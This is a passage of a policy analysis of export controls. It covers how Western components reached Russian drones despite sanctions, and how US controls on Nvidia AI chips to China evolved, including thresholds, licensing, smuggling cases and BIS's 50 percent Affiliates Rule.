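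Many Western products never pass through the West. For example, a trader in Ireland might have sold Russia an American phone assembled in China before the invasion, and a trader in Hong Kong could sell the same phone afterwards. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) tracks such goods using the trademarks in Russian customs declarations. Western brands made up about half of all Russian imports in the last ten months of 2021 and about 35 percent in the same months of 2023. Almost a quarter of the Western-branded goods that arrived under sanctions came by a new route, defined as a combination of product, brand and exporting country that did not appear in earlier records.

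For goods with military uses, traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the Western-branded trade that Russia had lost by 2023. Chinese and other non-Western brands replaced another 23 percent. More than half of the lost trade therefore had no replacement.

Egorov and colleagues found much less switching to other makers. They attribute almost all of the growth in Russia's imports of banned products from friendly countries to goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it to goods made in the sanctioning countries. The findings probably differ partly because Chupilkin and colleagues added up dollar values, which gives a few large categories of Chinese goods heavy weight, while Egorov and colleagues averaged over thousands of products, large and small.

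### The price of getting around the controls

Economists usually estimate import prices by dividing a shipment's value by its weight or the number of items. The result depends heavily on the comparison used.

*From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland paper, found that the prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. Fortune reported the paper's main figures in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French institute CEPII, found an even larger increase for strategic products.

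| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What China charges Russia for priority goods and what it charges other customers, 2025 | About 300% more |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers for priority goods and the world price, most of the war | Less than 50% more |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western-branded goods and the same products under other brands, after the sanctions | About 20–25% more |
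| Fortune | Median price of sanctioned goods in 2021 and 2024 | Up 87% from China, 9% from other countries |
| CEPII | Strategic products before and after the sanctions | Up 122% |
| Egorov and colleagues | Banned and unbanned products from all sources, to 2023 | No extra increase |

A premium of 300 percent means that Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers. Russia can pay this premium and still pay less than 50 percent above the world price. If a Chinese part normally sells for a quarter of the world price, a Russian buyer who pays four times the usual Chinese price pays about what a Western part would cost. Some of the premium may also reflect better goods, since one customs code can cover both a basic machine and an expensive one. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other customers did.

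The evidence of overcharging is strongest for computer-controlled machine tools. Before the war, Russia bought most of them from allied countries and paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. It then had to equip new arms factories and had almost no suppliers outside China. By 2025, the Chinese premium was close to 300 percent.

The dollar value of Russia's imports can rise even when Russia receives fewer goods. According to Fortune, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 percent from 2021 to 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, which means Russia was paying about twice as much per bearing.

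A steady price can also hide a decline in quality. Astrov, Teti and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy*, found that Russia had moved to lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. *Are Western Trade Sanctions Effective*, from the Vienna research institute wiiw, found little evidence that evasion had raised costs, and argued that the effect of the controls depends on how well cheaper goods can replace better ones. This is consistent with Egorov and colleagues finding no price increase in customs records, since those records would not show that Russia was getting worse goods at the old price.

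### What investigators found in the wreckage

In August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, over Kyiv region. It contained nearly 100 foreign components, according to Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). Of the twelve with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so none of the twelve could have come from a pre-war stockpile. One was a microcontroller marked as made by STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, in early February, about six months before the drone was shot down.

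*Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) lists the origins of 98 components from a downed Geran-4. Seventy-six were American, ten Chinese and seven Taiwanese. A Geran-5 from September had 115 components, 81 of them American. In the older and simpler Geran-2, Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Russia seems able to replace American parts in its basic drone but has not yet done so in the faster Geran-4 and Geran-5.

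Some Western chips now reach Russia inside larger Chinese products. Both new drones use a flight computer that contains Western electronics and is built in China for the Russian factory that assembles the drones. Ukrainian military intelligence also showed diplomats a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI on machines, from a Russian cruise missile, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* (2026).

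Ukrainian prosecutors say investigators have identified more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons since the invasion. The total shows that the problem is widespread, but not whether the controls are getting better or worse, because it also grows as Ukraine examines more wreckage. The brand on a component can also be misleading. Infineon, a German chipmaker, told journalists that a transistor bearing its name was probably counterfeit, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. A connector maker said its parts could have been stripped from civilian equipment.

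### Listing the intermediaries and warning the banks

Even under a country-wide control on Russia, some sales earlier in the supply chain can be legal. A distributor in Malaysia can lawfully sell an ordinary American chip to a trader in Shenzhen if it has no reason to suspect where the chip will go. The trader breaks the rules by sending the chip on to Russia, but may have little to fear from a foreign government. If the trader is listed, the distributor knows to stop selling to it.

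BIS, the Treasury and the EU have listed hundreds of intermediaries in third countries, and BIS has also listed the Hong Kong addresses that many of them share. The EU listed 60 more third-country companies and other bodies in 2026, according to TechRadar. Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) describes the kind of trade these listings are meant to stop. Niokr-Trade, a Moscow company, bought American-branded chips from distributors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and advertised an "unlimited assortment" of imported components.

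None of the trade studies isolates how listing an intermediary affects the flow of goods. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's envoy for sanctions, told the Kyiv Independent that parts usually pass through three or four front companies, and that governments should prosecute intermediaries as well as list them. Listing one company may delay a shipment, but somebody can register a replacement, as Li Fangwei did for years.

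Banks are harder to replace. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order threatening sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Sanctioned banks would lose their dollar business.

India provides the clearest evidence that this threat worked. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods there each month. Risinger and colleagues found that monthly purchases reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July the American deputy Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the association of Indian banks to warn them about such business. Purchases fell to $7 million in September. Shipments already under way could explain why they peaked a month after the letter. Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade at the time, so the warning may not account for the whole fall.

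The wider effect of the order is less certain. Astrov and colleagues credit American executive orders with holding down Russia's imports despite strong demand. But Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid to China, though a rise might be expected if Chinese banks had suddenly made payment riskier.

Governments have also pressed manufacturers to watch their distributors. According to Shumlianskyi, some manufacturers told Ukraine they had blocked a total of 20 attempts to obtain their parts, though Vlasiuk considered this far too little. The American company Vishay says it blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, but the Geran-4 contained a diode with Vishay markings from February 2026.

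Chupilkin and colleagues measured how manufacturers' decisions to leave Russia affected trade in their goods. They recorded the months in which each brand of each product arrived. Relative to non-Western brands, the chance of a shipment in a given month fell by 24 percentage points for brands whose owners had announced a complete withdrawal and by 15 points for those whose owners had mostly carried on. Goods from the brands that had withdrawn still reached Russia, but neutral traders took over more of that trade and prices rose further.

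### Did the controls weaken Russia's war effort?

The controls have failed if their aim was to deny Russia the parts for its weapons. Its newest drones contain American chips only months old, and production has grown. Russia made nearly 3,000 Geran drones a month in 2025, according to the January report in the Kyiv Independent. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia planned about 11,000 strike drones of all kinds for August 2026.

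The main evidence that the controls worked comes from the rest of Russian industry. Egorov and colleagues compared firms whose prewar imports included goods that were later banned with similar firms whose imports did not. The affected firms lost about 13 percent of their revenue in 2022 and 2023, and those in science and technology lost about 18 percent. The value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 percent. Firms that supplied the military did no better than the others, and some of the damage spread to companies that bought from the affected firms. These losses are relative to other Russian firms, so the economy as a whole could still have grown.

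Russia's imports of banned goods fell overall, but its imports of weapons components did not. One possible explanation is that a drone needs only about a hundred foreign electronic parts, most of them small. A government at war can give arms makers first claim on the chips that arrive and let other factories go short. It can also pay a large premium for these parts because they make up a modest share of a weapon's cost.

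It is harder to say how many more weapons Russia would have built without the controls. If Russia wanted twice as many components in 2023 as in 2021 but the controls held its imports at the 2021 level, the trade figures would show no fall, even though Russia got only half of what it wanted. Egorov and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in demand could have hidden such an effect. But the quick arrival of new chips suggests that arms makers are not waiting years for them, and Russia's rising drone output makes a severe shortage of parts unlikely.

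Evidence about the quality of substitute parts would help most, but there is little. UA.News' *Russian missiles continue to be manufactured using American microchips* (2026) reports Vlasiuk's statement that Russian missile makers tried domestic chips in 2025 and returned to American ones in 2026. If so, the domestic chips were probably worse, and a real cut in American supplies would have made the missiles less accurate. Russia could also still get American chips when it wanted them, if his account is right. Ukraine's investigators might learn more by comparing how often weapons with and without substitute parts miss or fail, but their published figures mostly give the parts' makers and dates.

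## AI chips for China

Training a large AI model takes thousands of powerful chips, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, far more than the parts needed to build a drone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. The United States first tried to keep them from particular Chinese institutions by listing those institutions. In October 2022 it began restricting exports of the chips to all of China.

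### From supercomputer centres to a whole country

In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and US officials believed China used them for nuclear weapons work. In June 2019 BIS listed five more organisations, which were developing a faster generation of supercomputers and had military ties. That October it listed AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In April 2021 it added seven more organisations, including the chip designer Phytium, for supporting China's military modernisation.

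None of this restricted the rest of the Chinese computer industry. A listed laboratory could ask an unlisted company to order chips for it, or use that company's computers, and the American supplier would probably never find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains the official concern. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing was removing the barriers between civilian and military research, which made it harder to tell which goods were for military use. A chip's design does not show how it will be used, since the same processor can run a chatbot, recognise faces or simulate a nuclear explosion.

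Officials now also had the more ambitious goal of limiting China's ability to develop advanced AI and supercomputers for military and surveillance purposes. Listing a few dozen institutions could not achieve this while every other Chinese company was free to buy the chips.

A rule BIS released on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and applications usually faced a presumption of denial. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them. The October rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and goods for any Chinese supercomputer above a set speed. BIS expected the chip controls to bring in about 1,600 more licence applications a year. It also added footnote 4 to the entries of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, extending the restrictions on them to many more foreign-made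 goods.

### Measuring a chip

A country-wide control on a kind of chip needs a definition that an exporter can check. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can carry out per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths roughly comparable. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

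Nvidia's A100, a common chip for training AI in 2022, can carry out 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, which a chip would reach with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. (BIS adopted the name TPP a year later, but the calculation was already the same.)

The 2022 rule's second condition was that a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because training a large model means linking many chips together. The A100 exchanged data at exactly that speed. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with its next chip, the H100, whose Chinese version was the H800. DeepSeek reported that it trained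 its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention around the start of 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test, as National Law Review notes, so the A800 and H800 also needed a licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together were as powerful.

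Under the revised rule, data-centre chips needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and their density was at least 5.92. For some weaker chips, exporters only had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection. These chips had a TPP of at least 2,400, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both figures were just below the limits, so the chip needed neither a licence nor a notification. But TPP does not measure how quickly a chip reads its memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference (running a model after training), so the H20 was more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

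| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Since late 2023 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Since April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Since its launch |

Any fixed threshold gives a manufacturer with customers in China good reason to build the best chip that the rules allow. Thresholds can still be useful, because the chips they allow are less powerful. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, so a Chinese company needed many more H20s than H100s to train the same model.

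### The headquarters test

The October 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies outside China. BIS cited press reports that they were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries, where it would normally approve applications, and added the headquarters test. Companies counted as Chinese under this test needed a licence everywhere and faced a presumption of denial in those additional countries.

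BIS wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from building data centres outside China to train their models. The test depends on ownership, so it did not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in someone else's data centre.

### Why BIS kept listing Chinese companies

Although the chips already needed a licence for everyone in China, BIS listed 13 companies and other bodies involved in chip design in October 2023, including Moore Threads and Biren, which were trying to compete with Nvidia. These companies rely on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Under the country-wide control, a foundry in Taiwan had to work out whether each Chinese design exceeded the thresholds, using information from a customer with a motive to understate the chip's performance. Under Footnote 4, the foundry needed a licence for the listed designers' chips regardless of the thresholds.

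Suppliers of chipmaking equipment had a similar problem. They could need a licence if a Chinese plant made advanced chips, but they did not always know which plants did, and some had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to name them. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies and other bodies to the list, including chip plants and equipment makers. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) describes footnote 5, which BIS attached to some entries to extend American rules to foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for the plants in those entries. Equipment from American companies' factories in Singapore and Malaysia could now need a licence, including some that could previously go to SMIC without one. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

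The same package included a new country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. Restricting sales only to named plants would have done little, because any other Chinese company could buy the memory and pass it on to a chip designer. Listing plants by name is practical for advanced processors, because only a handful of plants can make them and those plants are too large to hide.

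### Sophgo's order at TSMC

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a processor made by TSMC. Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC without a licence since 2020. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo had ordered a processor that matched the one in Huawei's chip, but it denied having any business with Huawei.

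Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed the order. Officials had worried about this kind of substitution before 2022. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the Sophgo design, and government officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million. Huawei's later 910C uses two of these processors, so two million would be enough for about a million 910Cs, more than Huawei's target for its main Ascend chip in 2026.

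The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to prevent such a case. In 2023 it told foundries to be suspicious of any order from a Chinese company for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the switches in a chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why that was not enough. A chip could exceed the performance thresholds with fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer could also order a chip just below that number and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The foundry might not notice, because contracts sometimes prevented it from analysing the customer's design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file.

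In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI. In January 2025 BIS listed 16 companies, including Sophgo, of which 14 were in China and two in Singapore. It also required foundries everywhere to presume that any processor made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology was a restricted AI chip, unless they could show otherwise.

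A foundry can do so if the designer is on an approved list or meets set criteria, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also check new customers more carefully and report on those that might divert chips. Foundries had relied on customers to tell them a chip's speed, but they know which manufacturing process they used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Listing Sophgo after the discovery could not recover the chips, but the new rule made it harder for another company to take its place.

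### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. The department reversed the decision that summer. In August President Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China in return for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

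Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia halted production with about 700,000 promised chips sitting idle. According to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*, Chinese regulators told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

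That December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than three times the TPP that triggered the original controls. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation could slow China's efforts to replace American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

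A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

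The US government's share rose to 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff when the chips arrive in the US from Taiwan for testing. The chips take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the detour gave Beijing another reason for suspicion, because it feared that someone might tamper with the chips on the way. The payment does not reduce the military risk of selling the chips, though the cap on numbers and the checks on buyers might.

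The United States licensed small quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips for China in February. In March, *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026) reported that Beijing had also approved many customers. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had still not delivered any, according to *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Chinese companies had held back after new guidance from Beijing.

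Some chips got through later in the year. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

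These figures are hard to reconcile. According to CNA, a server with eight H200s sold for about $300,000 in China in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 130,000 chips. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

Beijing appears to want to ration American chips without banning them entirely. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. By late 2026 the Chinese government was doing more than the American government to keep the H200 out of China.

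### How many chips smugglers bring in

Nobody records the illegal trade, so estimates of its size vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They had to extrapolate from press investigations and other indirect evidence, so the wide range reflects what is known better than the middle figure does.

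The Financial Times drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington halted H20 exports there in April 2025. The figure is a minimum because reporters can count only the deals they find. SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China* says that Reuters examined dozens of documents from Chinese buyers and found H200s in universities and data centres before any sale was legal. One professor in Beijing said openly that his laboratory had eight.

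Prices suggest that smuggled chips are available but scarce. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which nobody may legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Demand for AI chips had grown everywhere, so the controls may not account for the whole increase. Beijing's import restrictions also contributed, and some of the licensed H200s entered the mainland through middlemen.

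### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

American prosecutors have brought several cases since 2025. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with using a sham property company to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s before investigators stopped further shipments.

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced a larger case in Texas. A businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that workers in a warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200.

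A contractor for Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion diversion case in 2026, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*. If most of those servers reached China, this network would have moved more than twice the value that the Financial Times documented.

Other governments can prosecute the same trade under their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore does not enforce American export rules as such, but deceiving a supplier is a crime there. Li Fangwei's use of aliases similarly led to charges of falsifying bank records in New York.

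On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been reaching China illegally, a problem the company had long played down. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export laws. Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which supply data centres and cloud companies, and Huang said there were "sources of leakages" along the way (ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*).

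Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS had listed the previous month. But Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of having denied any evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news. Members of two House committees, who had questioned Huang and the general counsel earlier that week, said that the two had contradicted each other, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

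Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but gives no idea of its scale. Nvidia may not know the scale either, if it loses track of its chips after the first or second sale. The company has promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Congress is considering bills that would add further controls.

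### Why chips are easier to control than most parts, and why some still get through

A government has fewer companies to watch when it restricts AI chips than when it restricts drone parts. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and TSMC makes nearly all of them, and both companies obey American rules. Two Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The microcontrollers in Russian drones are sold by distributors all over the world.

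The high price of AI chips also makes them easier to control, because a supplier can afford to investigate the buyer of a $300,000 server but not the buyer of a $3 diode. Training AI models also takes many chips in one place, with a great deal of electricity and cooling, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites, suppliers and former employees. But a few dozen chips are enough for a university laboratory or for some weapons research, so controls that slow an AI company may do little to stop a military user.

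A single chip is small and easy to carry. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a Chinese student had flown home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage. The high price that justifies checking customers also makes smuggling very profitable. A data centre can resell its chips after a year or two, and they work as well as before. The best protection may be that the chips become outdated quickly. A smuggled A100 still runs, but anyone using it to train a leading model in 2026 is competing against companies with chips many times faster.

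### Has China fallen behind?

Chinese companies still produce strong AI models despite four years of controls. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot AI has had great success with Kimi, a model anyone can download. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because Chinese developers have still been able to use American chips. They bought A800s, H800s and H20s legally, and Warren put Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China at nearly a million. They have also rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones. Their success came under the controls as Washington applied them, gaps included, so it cannot show what tighter controls would have done.

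Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia chips show a shortage of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards in 2026 for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card is much weaker than the H200, but Nvidia can sell it to China under the export rules. The companies mainly wanted it for inference, where Beijing most wants them to use Chinese chips. They are unlikely to have ordered so many if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could have met their needs. Nvidia told its partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for.

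Huang has argued for years that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their competitors from the market. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, and he says its share of the data-centre segment has fallen to almost nothing. Investors have responded by backing Chinese chipmakers. Moore Threads, which BIS listed in 2023, raised about $1.1 billion when it went public in December 2025, and its shares rose 500 percent on the first day. The share price of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had more than doubled in a year.

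The controls probably sped up this investment, but so did China's older subsidies. Since August 2025, Beijing has also been turning away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. These refusals weaken the case for selling H200s to slow China's chipmakers, because Beijing can admit enough H200s to help its AI companies train models and still reserve most of the market for Chinese chips.

Chinese chipmakers need more than money and customers. Huawei relies on SMIC, which cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese memory makers are years behind the Korean ones. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while controls on equipment and memory limit the supply. Whether the policy overall slows China or helps it therefore depends largely on equipment and memory. If Chinese companies learn to make both in quantity, the years without Nvidia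 will have given them a large home market. So far they have not, and their customers are paying $900,000 for a server with eight chips of Nvidia's previous generation.

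## Extending a listing to subsidiaries

Many companies on the Entity List own dozens of others, and until September 2025 American suppliers could sell to most of these subsidiaries as if the parent were not listed. Under what BIS called the "legally distinct" standard, a listed chipmaker in Shanghai could set up a trading company in the same building, and the new company could order ordinary American goods without a licence. BIS had to keep adding subsidiaries to the list, as it had for India and Pakistan in 1998.

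The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more, starting on 29 September 2025. The rule covers the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parts of the Treasury's SDN List. It excludes American subsidiaries and companies whose only link to the Entity List is a parent at a listed address, such as the office of a Hong Kong company secretary.

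### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

BIS took the threshold from the Treasury, which has applied a 50 percent rule to its sanctions since 2008 and has added together the stakes of different sanctioned owners since 2014. Treasury sanctions freeze the property of people on the SDN List, and the Treasury treats a company as their property if they own half or more of it.

Export controls are concerned with where goods end up, so BIS needed a different justification, and it argued that a company with a listed owner might pass goods on to that owner. It chose the Treasury's threshold largely because exporters already had to check for it, and it asked the public whether a lower one would be better.

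Suppose two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of a customer. Their stakes add up to 50 percent, which is enough for the rule to apply. If the two owners have different entries, the customer gets the stricter one, even if it belongs to the owner of the smaller stake.

The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a listed company owns half of B, the rule covers B. If B owns half of C, the rule covers C as well, because B's entire stake counts as restricted, even though the listed company's economic share of C is only 25 percent. But if the listed company owns 49 percent of B, and B owns all of C, the rule covers neither, although the listed company's economic share of C is 49 percent.

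| Who owns the customer | Listed companies' economic share | Does the rule cover the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies, with 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| B owns 50%, and a listed company owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| B owns 100%, and a listed company owns 49% of B | 49% | No |
| A listed company owns 49% and controls the board | 49% | No |

The last customer in the table may be the most likely of the four to do what its listed owner wants. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the test depends on ownership, not control, so board seats and management rights do not count. BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake or a shared board as a warning sign, and it can still list such a company by name.

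The Treasury has considered more than the percentage owned. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+, a Russian energy and metals group, after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to 45 percent. It also required him to accept limits on his voting rights and a mostly independent board. BIS needed a simple test because an exporter screening customers cannot negotiate such terms. However, a listed company can pass that test by selling a few shares to a friendly buyer.

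### The duty to investigate

Exporters may normally rely on what a customer tells them unless something looks suspicious. BIS calls such warning signs red flags, and the Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29. Under it, an exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer must find out how much. If the exporter can't, it must apply for a licence or find a licence exception that fits. The application must name the listed owners and describe the attempts to establish their stakes.

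BIS can penalise a company for selling to a covered subsidiary even if the company did not know who owned the subsidiary, although ignorance may reduce the penalty. In practice, anyone who sells abroad, even a wholesaler of cooling fans, would have to research who owns their customers. The headquarters test for AI chips also requires this kind of research, but only for a small number of very expensive products.

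The US government publishes a combined list of restricted parties that exporters can search by name. Under the Affiliates Rule, this list would no longer be complete, so exporters would also need to check company registers or commercial ownership databases. Those sources are least reliable for private companies in countries with secretive registers, and these companies are often the customers that BIS worries about most.

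### How many companies the rule covers

Koren and Spicher's figure of 20,000 additional companies in China is about six times the number of names on the whole Entity List. In October 2025, China's commerce ministry spoke of thousands of Chinese companies. Ownership records are incomplete, so nobody can give an exact number and exporters find the rule hard to follow.

BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year, or roughly one for every 80 of those 20,000 companies. Many of the subsidiaries probably buy little or nothing that is subject to the EAR. And as with India after 1998, suppliers who expect a refusal may not apply at all.

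BIS's official estimate of the burden covers only the time needed to fill in applications, which it puts at about half an hour each, or some 120 hours a year for all American exporters together. BIS acknowledged that checking ownership would take more time and money than checking names, but did not estimate how much more.

### Nexperia and the rare-earth controls

One of the newly covered companies was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had listed in December 2024. A temporary licence for subsidiaries in allied countries delayed the restrictions on Nexperia's Dutch operations by about two months.

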